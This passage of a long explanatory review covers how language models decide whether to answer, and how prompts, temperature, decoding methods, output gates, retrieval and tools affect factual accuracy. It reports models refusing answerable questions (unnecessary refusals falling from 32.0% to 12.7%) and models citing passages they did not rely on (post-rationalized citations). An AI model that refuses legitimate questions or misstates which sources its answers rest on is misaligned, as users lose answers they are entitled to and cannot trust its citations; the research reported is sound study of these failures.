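To improve the decisions, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network that takes the contributions of the selected components as input and decides whether the model should answer. The share of correct decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%. The same kind of network gave almost no improvement with randomly chosen components, so the selected ones contain useful information that the margin loses by adding all the contributions together. The network trained on the selected components also improved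 decisions on two sets of questions it had not been trained on, by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

Most of the improvement came from a drop in unnecessary refusals, from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. Judging by the published figures, the share of unanswerable questions that the system answered fell much less, from about 30% to about 25%. The gain belongs to the model and the added network together, since the model's weights and the answers it would have given are unchanged.

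A model seems to rely partly on the same mechanism to refuse a harmful request and to answer that it doesn't know. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared pairs of questions that differed only in whether there was a reason to abstain, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. They calculated separate directions for fictional subjects, ambiguous questions and harmful requests, and used them to steer two small models. When they asked one of these, Qwen3-4B, who played a made-up film character, it replied that it didn't recall the character. After they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an actress who doesn't exist. The directions for harmful requests and fictional subjects had a cosine similarity of only 0.19, so the overlap is partial. Itai and colleagues measured whether the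 models abstained but not whether their answers were correct.

*H-Neurons* (2025) found a similar connection. Turning up neurons associated with hallucination made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading contexts, agree with the user and comply with harmful instructions. These neurons seem to reflect a general tendency to go along with a request, which can produce a false answer even if the neurons carry no information about what is false.

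### Answering and telling the truth

An example from Nguyen and colleagues shows that deciding whether to answer is different from deciding what is true. They gave Ministral 3B a passage about an election in which many of the Labour Party's key figures lost their seats, and asked, "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" The model replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The researchers count this as a failure to abstain, because the question assumes something the passage contradicts. But the reply corrects the false assumption and is close to what the passage says, so labelling a question "unanswerable" doesn't mean that every answer to it would be false.

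The reverse case matters more in practice. The question about Karpathy's papers has many correct answers, so deciding to answer it would count as correct in this kind of test even if the model then named the wrong paper. Nguyen and colleagues say their study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions. Detecting those would require something closer to a truth probe, or a signal about the particular fact and not just the subject.

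Of the five tests for a factual mode, the mechanism does best on internal cause, because researchers have identified relevant activations and changed the model's behaviour by altering them. It also partly passes the switching test, since Claude guessed "Pickleball" without chat formatting and declined to answer with it, using the same weights. But chat formatting changes much else about a model's output, and the default refusal can't apply in every chat. If a user asks for a story about a tennis player called Michael Batkin, the model has to invent facts about him instead of declining. These experiments didn't measure the can't-answer features during such a story, so they don't show whether writing fiction turns the features off or the model invents facts despite them.

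In the abstention test, the signals separate answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but they still misclassify many questions of both types. Stronger rewards for abstaining could shift the balance between the two kinds of error without making the signals more accurate.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their analysis on two models with 27 and 35 billion weights and found similar gains from the added network, but this is weak evidence about much larger systems. Their first-token measure agreed with a check of the complete reply in 97.6% of cases. Most exceptions were replies that started as an answer and then changed course. The measure would be harder to apply to a model that writes out its reasoning first, because its first token would begin the reasoning, not the answer.

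It is also poorly suited to long answers. A model writing a biography may be able to state the subject's profession and nationality correctly but not the year of birth. The first token can show that the model has started to write about the person, but the choice to state or omit the year comes several sentences later.

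## Prompts, sampling settings and factuality controls

Users and developers can change the text a model reads, the rule that picks each token, and what happens to an answer before anyone sees it, though someone chatting with the model can't turn its known-answer features up or down. Common advice such as "turn the temperature down" or "tell it to be accurate" assumes that changing the sampling settings or the prompt makes a model more truthful.

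### Temperature

Temperature is a number, T, that controls how random the choice of token is. It turns the model's score for each token, the logit zᵢ, into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1, the program uses the model's probabilities as they are. Any other positive setting has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so programs take the most probable token.

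Suppose a question has three possible answers, each one token long. The model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.40, the right answer 0.35 and the other wrong answer 0.25. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the probabilities are squared to give 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.345, gives the third row of the table.

| Temperature | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
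|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, no temperature gives the right answer more than about a 36% chance, and at zero the user gets the same wrong answer every time. If the right answer had been the most probable one, a temperature of zero would have made it certain. Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent but never changes which answer is most probable, so it helps only where that answer is already right. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of industrial uses, also accepts that a low temperature makes answers more repeatable, but not that it can correct missing, outdated or wrong associations in the weights.

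Experiments can exaggerate the effect of temperature on accuracy if they start from questions the model gets right. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, and some small models lost over 60% of their accuracy. But the experiment used only questions that each model had already answered correctly, so extra randomness could lower accuracy but hardly raise it. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on all 1,094 of its questions. In four open models, the share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, which was not significant.

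A low temperature can also increase some errors. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models on questions about supplied documents. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in roughly 60% of cases, but higher temperatures made most models less likely to invent an answer that the documents didn't contain. This may be because abstaining was often the second most likely response. If a model gives the start of an answer a probability of 0.55 and the start of an abstention 0.45, it always answers at a temperature of zero but abstains 45% of the time at a temperature of one. Temperature changed overall accuracy by only one to four points in the six models that Roig examined closely, while accuracy differed by 72 points between the worst model and the best.

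Temperature is therefore a scale of randomness, and changing it doesn't make a model's assertions depend more closely on its evidence. Some current models don't let users adjust it. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, as well as top-p and top-k, two settings that restrict sampling to the more probable tokens.

### Source labels and instructions

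Unlike temperature, the prompt can change which answer is most probable. An early and explicit example was CTRL, a model Salesforce released in 2019. Each of its training texts began with a control code that named its source or type, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews, and a user could start a prompt with the same code to get similar text. Under the persona hypothesis, a control code gives more weight to one group of speakers, which helps only if that group is more accurate than the others on the question.

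Tianyu Gao and colleagues returned to the idea in 2025 with metadata conditioning, in which the model sees the web address of each text during much of its training. Putting an address in the prompt could then steer the finished model. Adding factquizmaster.com, an address the researchers had made up, improved its answers to common-knowledge questions. The model can't have learned facts from an invented site, so the name must have worked by suggesting a kind of text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) distinguishes web addresses, which help a model learn, from topic labels, which guide what it writes.

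Wording a prompt differently can have a similar effect without special training. In 2023, Orion Weller and colleagues added phrases such as "According to Wikipedia" to questions and measured how much of each answer appeared word for word in Wikipedia. The overlap rose, and it fell when the prompt asked the model to avoid Wikipedia's text. This comes close to passing the switching test, since the weights stayed the same and prompts could move the overlap in either direction. But overlap doesn't measure truth, because a true sentence in new words would score badly and a copied sentence can be about the wrong person.

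In 2023, Microsoft let Bing Chat users choose between creative, balanced and precise settings with a button, much like the switch people imagine for a factual mode. The chatbot also searched the web, so users could not tell whether a better answer in the precise setting came from the pages it found or from a change in how the model itself worked.

Instructions to be truthful can also shape a model during training. In *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss team had other models write answers under system prompts that asked for qualities such as truthfulness, honesty or helpfulness. The team added ten answers from its own model, also called Apertus. A separate reward model scored all the answers for general quality, and training favoured those with higher scores. The truthfulness prompts therefore influenced which answers were available, but the reward model determined which ones Apertus learned to prefer.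 This process doesn't give users a factual mode they can switch on, though developers can train optional modes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, reports an optional "thinking mode" in the next version of the model.

### Comparing a true label with a false one

If telling a model that the next statement is true put it into a factual mode, true statements should become more likely relative to false ones. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, provide a way to check this, although they designed it to score finished claims and not to control what a model writes. They measure the probability of a claim after an introduction such as "The following statement is factually true:" and again after the same introduction with "false". The evidence for a claim y of L tokens is

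E(y) = [ln q(y | true) − ln q(y | false)] / L

where q is the probability the model gives to the whole claim. They average E over five differently worded pairs of introductions and convert it into a confidence:

confidence = σ(E + α)

Here σ is the function that probes use to turn a score into a probability, and α, which reflects how common true claims are, is zero if half the claims are true.

Suppose a six-token claim has a probability of 0.0006 after the "true" introduction and 0.0002 after the "false" one. The ratio is 3, its logarithm is 1.10, and dividing by six gives 0.18, so the confidence is about 0.55. Anything that makes the claim unlikely after both introductions, such as a rare word, cancels out. Dividing by length keeps the scores close to 0.5. Without it, the confidence here would be 0.75.

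Srey and colleagues tested 12 pairs of base and post-trained models, with up to 14 billion weights, on short statements in eight languages. The average AUROC was 0.69, but it was higher in English (0.78) and lower in Hindi (0.58). Asking the models directly whether each statement was true also gave an average of 0.69. The numerical confidence depends on knowing what share of the claims are true. When the mix of true and false claims was very uneven and α stayed at zero, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to 0.4.

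So the word "true" shifts the odds towards true statements, but only moderately. The shift is weaker in post-trained models with chat formatting, the kind people normally talk to, which had an average AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.74 for base models. A prompt that announces facts is therefore unlikely to switch a model into a factual mode, at least in models of this size.

A better signal might still improve what a model writes. Srey and colleagues fine-tuned a model with four billion weights so that true or false claims in Hindi received scores closer to those of their English translations. The share of correct claims then rose from 27% to 33%, averaged over 50 biographies in Hindi, and the average number of correct claims per biography rose from 3.2 to 3.6. But the change is in the weights, so the user can't turn it off.

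### Changing how the program picks tokens

Decoding is the step that turns the model's scores into a choice of token. Besides temperature, a common decoding method is nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some value p, such as 0.9, and samples from that set. Nayeon Lee and colleagues adapted it in 2022 to make text more factual. They argued that randomness does more harm late in a sentence, where the words have to fit what the sentence has already said, than at the start. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the set as the sentence goes on:

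pₜ = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ controls how fast the set shrinks, and ω keeps it from shrinking too far. If p and λ are both 0.9 and ω is 0.3, the program picks the first token from the top 90% of the probability and the tenth from the top 35%. It starts again at 90% with the next sentence. Like a low temperature, this reduces the chance of an unlikely token but can't put the right answer ahead of a more probable wrong one.

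DoLa, which Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, can change the order. It is based on the idea that factual knowledge affects a model's predictions mostly in the later layers. The program reads a prediction from an earlier layer as well as the final one, and prefers tokens whose probability has risen most between the two:

score(token) = ln p_final(token) − ln p_early(token)

Suppose the earlier layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 and "Canberra" 0.10, while the final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. "Sydney" has risen by a factor of about 1.1 and "Canberra" by a factor of 4, so DoLa picks "Canberra". The same rule could reject a right answer that already had a high probability in the earlier layer. DoLa limits this risk, and the risk of picking nonsense, by considering only tokens with a reasonably high probability in the final layer.

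Chuang and colleagues reported gains of 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA for the original LLaMA models. Those results are weak evidence about current models because, as with activation steering, a gain on one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

A user could turn either decoding method on or off, or adjust its strength. But both act after the model has computed its activations for a given text, and they leave those activations unchanged. Under the definition used here, they can make a system more accurate without putting the model into a different state.

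### Asking for a level of factuality

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, tried to train a factuality control into the model itself. The user asks for a biography and adds a level, c, such as 80%. The answer meets that level if at least 80% of its individual facts agree with Wikipedia. Nobody had written biographies at different levels of factuality for a model to learn from, so the researchers produced them automatically:

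1. Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, writes a biography with no restrictions.
2. GPT-4 splits the biography into separate facts.
3. Mistral judges whether each fact is true or false, and the probability it gives to "True" rather than "False" is its confidence in that fact.
4. The program removes the facts with the lowest confidence, one at a time, until the rest meet the level c.
5. GPT-4 joins the remaining facts into a paragraph, keeping the original wording where it can.

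Suppose six of a biography's ten facts are correct and c is 80%. If the three facts with the lowest confidence are all wrong, removing them leaves six correct facts out of seven, or 86%, and the program stops. If some of those three are correct, the program has to remove more, and the biography loses true details as well as false ones. The program uses Wikipedia to determine when to stop, but it removes facts in order of Mistral's own confidence, lowest first. The examples therefore teach the model to leave out the facts in which it has the least confidence.

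The researchers fine-tuned Mistral on 3,302 such examples, with levels from 10% to 100%, and tested it on 183 people who were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of biographies that met each level.

| | c = 80% | c = 90% | c = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No level in the prompt | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Level in the prompt, no training | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Level in the prompt, after training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

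Before training, asking the model for more reliable information didn't help. After training, the average share of correct facts rose with the requested level of reliability. The weights are the same at every level, so the number in the prompt must be changing how the model writes. This makes the method the clearest example of a factuality scale that a user can control.

This factuality control is not yet reliable. More than three quarters of the biographies missed the requested level at each of these settings. Gong and colleagues report a relative improvement of 17.2% at the 80% level, which amounts to about five more biographies out of 183. The settings also don't work as a simple scale. Someone who wanted at least 80% would have done better to ask for 100%, since a biography with no errors meets both levels.

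Part of the difficulty may come from a mismatch between the instruction and the test. The instruction is to give information that the model is, say, 80% confident about, but the model passes the test only if at least 80% of its facts are correct. Even a perfectly calibrated model could follow the instruction and fail the test. If a biography has ten independent facts, each with an 80% chance of being right, fewer than eight will be right about 32% of the time.

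A stricter level also reduces detail, because the training examples become more factual only by leaving things out. At about the same accuracy, the trained model included more facts than the untrained one, though Gong and colleagues say the gap was not large. Their measure of detail counts every fact, right or wrong, so it doesn't directly show how much true information a reader gets. They tested only English biographies and one small model, so it's unclear whether the control would work on other subjects.

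### Blocking unsupported answers

An output gate checks an answer after the model has produced it and decides whether the user gets to see it. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a gate that works without access to a model's activations. It calculates a support deficit:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority. P is how similar the answer stays when the program rewords the question, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. All three run from 0 to 1. The gate blocks an answer if its deficit, S, is above 0.55. An answer with A = 1, P = 0.5 and C = 0.3 has a deficit of 0.4 and passes.

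The agreement score only works if the model's answers can vary. At a temperature of zero, the three samples would normally be identical, A would be 1 for every question, and the gate would lose one of its signals. Hintsanen used a temperature of 0.7.

The main test had 50 questions. Ten were answerable from the supplied text. For the other 40, the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, or the prompt required a confident answer to an unanswerable question. Hintsanen compared the gate with a system prompt instructing the model to abstain when it lacked evidence. The table shows how many of the 50 answers were unsupported or wrong.

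| Model | No control | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 25 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

For the two newer models, the instruction alone did as well as the combination. The instruction also caused the only unnecessary abstentions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate blocked none. A difference of one question is too small to support a general claim about which method causes too many abstentions.

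The gate's main weakness was contradictory sources, where it let through 70% of the answers from the two newer models. These models picked one source and kept repeating its answer, which gave them good scores on all three signals. Consistency is a poor guide to truth here, as is a low temperature, because a model can be wrong in the same way every time. The combined system also needs 22 model calls per question, by Hintsanen's estimate.

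In a second test, the models received 100 TruthfulQA questions with no supporting text. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. No model abstained on any question without a control, but all three abstained on at least 98 with the gate. However, a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100, and this one blocks nearly everything when there is no text. C is then zero, so an answer passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35. If the three sampled answers all differ, A is a third, and the gate blocks the answer however stable it is under rewording.

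The gate turns a scale into a yes-or-no decision, but it belongs to the surrounding system and doesn't change how the model writes its answers. The instruction looks more like a switch in the model. With the same weights, it made GPT-4o decline all 100 questions it had previously answered, and in the main test GPT-4o still answered nine of the ten questions it had evidence for. However, GPT-4o presumably knows the answers to many TruthfulQA questions, so it may have followed a simple rule that no text means no answer, without consulting its stored knowledge. A fairer test would mix well-known facts with obscure ones, supply no text, and tell the model to answer only what it knows.

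## Retrieval and tool use

Hintsanen chose the supporting text for each question in advance. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program instead looks for documents related to the question and passes them to the model before it answers. An answer is grounded if it is based on supplied documents or tool results, so that a reader can check it against them.

### From a question to a grounded answer

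Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built a system that works in five steps:

1. Before any questions arrive, a small network turns each of 21 million passages from Wikipedia into a list of numbers, d(z), where z is the passage.
2. When a user asks a question x, a second network turns it into a list of the same length, q(x).
3. The program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It keeps the five or ten passages with the highest totals and converts the totals into weights, p(z | x), in the same way as a model converts logits into probabilities.
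4. A language model reads the question together with each passage and gives a probability to every possible answer y.
5. The program averages these probabilities, counting each passage according to its weight:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The sum covers only the retrieved passages, so it is an approximation. Suppose the question is when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the program finds two passages. One describes the opening, has a weight of 0.7 and leads the model to give "1932" a probability of 0.9. The other describes the start of construction, has a weight of 0.3 and leads the model to give "1932" a probability of 0.2. The overall probability of "1932" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

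Lewis and colleagues trained the language model and the question network together by raising the probability of correct answers. A passage gained weight if it made the correct answer more likely, so they didn't need to label the right passage for each question. Many later systems skip the explicit sum over passages and put all the passages into one prompt, so the model weights them implicitly.

Lewis and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the documents by swapping one copy of Wikipedia for another. They asked about 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018.

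| Documents | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia of 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia of 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The weights were the same in both rows, so the documents must account for most of the difference. The 12% may come partly from pages that mention a leader's predecessor and partly from knowledge stored in the weights. On another set of questions, the system was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

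### Learning to search and cite

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues let GPT-3 run its own searches in a text-only browser. At each step the model wrote a command, such as one to run a search or quote a passage, and a program carried it out. The researchers trained the model on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and used most of them to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true but only 54% were both true and informative, since a reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true.

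GopherCite, a model with 280 billion weights from DeepMind, adds a word-for-word quotation to each answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, made the quotations exact by allowing only tokens that continued a passage in the source. The model writes the answer first:

P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents)

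The model has the documents both when it writes the answer and when it chooses the quotation, so the answer may well be based on them. But it chooses the quotation to fit an answer it has already written, and Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quotation was the real reason for the answer.

Human raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers to a set of factual questions both plausible and supported by the accompanying quotation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest reward-model scores, the figure rose to 90% for the rest. Menick and colleagues warn that a supported answer can still be false, because the system accepted whatever pages Google returned.

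### What has to go right

A true answer with an honest citation depends on four separate things.

| Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The source is true | A web page repeats a common misconception |
| The search finds it | The best source blocks the search program |
| The answer follows it | The model gives an outdated fact from training instead |
| The citation names what the answer rested on | The model answers from memory and then cites a passage with similar wording |

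Search results can depend on business arrangements as well as relevance. City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources* describes a study by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, in which ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC in answers about the news. Google's AI Overviews cited it in 52.5% of responses. Some publishers license their articles to AI companies and others try to block those companies from using them, which seems to explain the BBC's absence from some tools. If a search leaves out the BBC, a model that follows the retrieved documents perfectly will still miss anything only the BBC reported.

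### Altering the document

The sensitivity test for a factual mode can show whether an answer follows its source. Suppose a tester asks three models when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, first with a correct text, then with the same text but the year changed to 1934, and then with no text.

| Supplied text | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year given as 1932 | 1932 | 1932 | 1932 |
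| Year altered to 1934 | 1934 | 1932 | "1934 according to this text, but I believe it was 1932" |
| None | "I don't know" | 1932 | 1932 |

Model A's answer changes with the document, so it depends on that evidence, while Model B's answer stays the same and comes from stored knowledge. All three models look equally good when given the correct text, so a benchmark that uses only accurate documents can't tell them apart. The tester should also use a temperature of zero or repeat each question many times to rule out chance.

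A model that follows the document it is given suits someone who wants to know what a contract or an article says. If the document is forged, a model that relies on what it learned in training is more useful. A third kind of model uses both sources and reports any conflict between them, which a factual mode seems to require.

### A control for following documents

Earlier experiments found that when a document conflicts with a model's stored knowledge, the model follows the document on some questions and its stored knowledge on others. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of the model's computation that determines which one it follows. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a false text, such as "The capital of France is London", with a question and an instruction to use the text or ignore it. They counted a pair of answers as correct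 only if the model replied "London" when told to use the text and "Paris" when told to ignore it. A model that always follows the text would get half of the individual answers right but no pairs.

After fine-tuning on examples of this task, the model had a pair accuracy of 95%. Minder and colleagues compared its activations on prompts that differed only in the instruction. Copying the output of the attention components in layers 12 to 16 from one prompt to the other was enough to switch the answer. The answer seemed to enter the computation later, around layer 24. So the model apparently selects a source before retrieving the answer from it.

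In layer 16, the researchers found a single direction, u, that carries this choice. They set its value by hand:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

The second term removes the existing component of the activations h along the unit vector u. The third adds a fixed amount along u, with c = 6 for following the text and c = −6 for using stored knowledge. Without any instruction in the prompt, this control gave a pair accuracy of 83%. The same direction gave a pair accuracy of 73% in the ordinary chat version of the model, which had no training on the task. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

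Fine-tuning therefore seems to have used a control the model already had. This control works more reliably when the model can copy the answer from the text than when it has to work the answer out. For example, if the question is (5 + 1)/2 and the text states that 5 = 9, the model has to work out that the answer is now 5 instead of 3.

This control, like the steering towards documents in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, selects a source without checking whether it is right. The experimenter also has to choose the setting. Minder and colleagues leave it to future work to train a model that determines when to rely on a document.

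### Citations added afterwards

A model can give a correct answer and cite a passage that supports it without having used that passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization, in which the model arrives at an answer without regard to the retrieved documents and then looks for one that supports it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, adapted a test for it from that work:

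1. A model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from one of the sentences into a passage which that sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again, and the program checks whether the sentence now cites the altered passage.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the words "Heath Ledger plays the" were added to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

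The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three question sets that use Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set that uses other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia result as roughly one sentence in seven, but the combined rate for the three sets is 13%, which is closer to one in eight.

They also measured how often the model would have cited the passage without the added words. In the main test this never happens, because the original answer doesn't cite the passage and the same prompt at a temperature of zero produces the same answer. Another version of the test adds the words to a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. The new answer cites that passage at least once in 79 to 90% of cases, but the figure without the added words is 100%, so the high rate doesn't show that the added words cause the citations.

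Three search agents built from the same Qwen model did no better. Their developers had trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, regardless of whether the citations were honest. Two were statistically indistinguishable from the original model. The third moved its citations slightly more often, with a clear difference of three percentage points on the web pages. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them run their own searches, as they normally do.

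The test provides less clear evidence about the original citations. Once the four words are in the television summary, a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but did not check by hand how often it applied. The results do show that similar wording can determine a citation. To find out whether the answer depended on the Ledger article, a tester would have to alter or remove that article, as in the bridge example.

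Readers are unlikely to notice a misplaced citation. In a survey reported in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click from a chatbot to its sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Even a reader who opens a wrongly cited passage might find the right words there and accept the citation.

### Calculators, code and databases

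When a language model uses a calculator, the answer is computed outside the model. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding program pauses text generation, runs the calculation and adds the result to the prompt. The model then continues from the longer text. Code and database queries work the same way, except that the model writes a short program or a query instead of a calculation.

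Suppose a shop's sales rose from 1,250 to 1,400 and the owner asks for the percentage increase. The correct calculation is (1,400 − 1,250)/1,250 = 0.12, or 12%. A calculator makes an arithmetic mistake very unlikely, but the system can still go wrong in three places:

- Choosing the tool: the model estimates the increase from memory and replies "about 15%".
- Writing the request: it divides by 1,400, and the calculator correctly returns 0.107.
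- Reading the result: the calculator returns 0.12, and the model reports an increase of 0.12%.

A mistake in the model's request to a tool can be hard to see because the output is exact. A database query that counts orders when the user asked about customers will return a precise count of the wrong thing. An empty result may mean that a customer placed no orders or that the model misspelled her name, and a careful system would check which before reporting no orders.

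Tools also change when a model should abstain. An agent is a system in which a model uses tools to take a series of actions, such as searching, editing files or making payments. *AgentAbstain* (2026) argues that abstaining is harder for agents than for models that only answer questions, because an agent may discover a reason to stop only after it has started using its tools, and some of its actions are irreversible. For example, an agent may not be able to recover a payment.

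### How often grounded systems fail

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks from Google, measures two kinds of grounding separately. One test supplies a document and checks whether a long answer stays within it. The other lets the model use a search tool to answer factual questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that automated judges counted as accurate.

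| Model | Supplied document | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 |

These figures date from December 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the table. The best model for supplied documents still fell short on about a quarter of answers, and the best for search on about a sixth. Some of these failures may be abstentions rather than false statements, since an accuracy score doesn't separate the two. The two columns use different questions, so the higher search score doesn't mean that searching is easier than reading. But the models rank differently in the two columns, which suggests that finding the right answer and keeping to a given text are partly separate abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score in one column and the lowest in the other,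 and o3 is far behind with supplied documents but not with search.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied assistants as ordinary people use them. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries reviewed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, one of the broadcasters, reports that the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, with serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Since these add up to more than 45%, some answers must have had both.

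Much of the difference between assistants came from sourcing. The EBU (2025) found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, more than double the rate for the others. Sourcing problems alone affected 72% of Gemini's answers and under 25% of each other assistant's (The News International, *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*).

It also mentions that ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope several months after his death. The answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. The assistant may not have searched, the search may have returned an old page, or it may have returned a current page that the model didn't use.

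The study found some improvement since a similar BBC study earlier in 2025. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (2026) describes a Polish replication, presented in January 2026, that produced similar results. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in July 2026. Those figures are the best available here for news, but the assistants have changed since, and the figures don't measure error rates on other subjects.

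### Training a search agent to abstain

A search agent that receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else has no reason to admit that its search failed. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, added a reward for abstaining that depends on the question. They first measured p, the share of attempts on which an earlier version of the agent answered the question correctly, and then set

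reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

The "courage" factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and lower values make abstaining less rewarding. At γ = 0.2, which gave the best results, the reward for abstaining is about 0.02 on a question with a 90% success rate, 0.21 at 30% and 0.45 at 5%.

On the question where abstaining earns a reward of 0.21, the agent does better by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 21%. That chance depends on what it has found in the current search, so the reward favours answering after a good search and abstaining after a bad one. The training program also lowers the reward for abstaining when the agent abstains more often than expected, and raises it when the agent abstains less often.

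Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they had first trained on successful searches by a stronger model. The table shows average results on three sets of questions that require several pieces of information. The shares of wrong answers follow from the other published figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
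| Set for each question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Training with a reward set for each question reduced wrong answers by almost 16 percentage points and correct ones by only about two. If the original agent had abstained at random on 19% of the questions, it would have lost about ten points of correct answers. The training therefore made abstention selective, whereas the changes to Nguyen and colleagues' circuit only exchanged one kind of error for the other. The fixed reward reduced wrong answers by about as much as the per-question reward, but it reduced correct ones by four points more.

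A fixed reward for abstaining worked much worse without the initial training in search. Even a reward of 0.05 led the agent to abstain on 99.9% of questions, presumably because early in training a small certain reward was worth more than the slim chance of completing a search it hadn't yet learned to do.

The main evidence comes from one small model searching an old copy of Wikipedia, and more than a quarter of its answers were still wrong. Two of the three test sets came from the same sources as the training questions, though the questions were different, so the averages are weak evidence of transfer to other subjects. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent may learn to abstain more often on minority cultures and less common languages, because models tend to know less about them.

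### The system or the model

Those who attribute reliability to the whole system can cite the swapped copies of Wikipedia. The language model stayed the same, but whether its answers about world leaders were right depended on which copy it was given. A retrieval system also has what Reynolds calls live answerability, because a correction to a page can reach the next answer without further training. The system loses that link to the world if the search program or the calculator is removed.

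Documents have little effect on a model that doesn't use them, and three results show differences that must come from the model itself. On the FACTS test with supplied documents, models scored between 29% and 74%. Zhang and colleagues' agents had the same search engine and starting model but gave wrong answers at different rates. Minder and colleagues kept the document and question the same and changed the model's answer by changing one number inside it.

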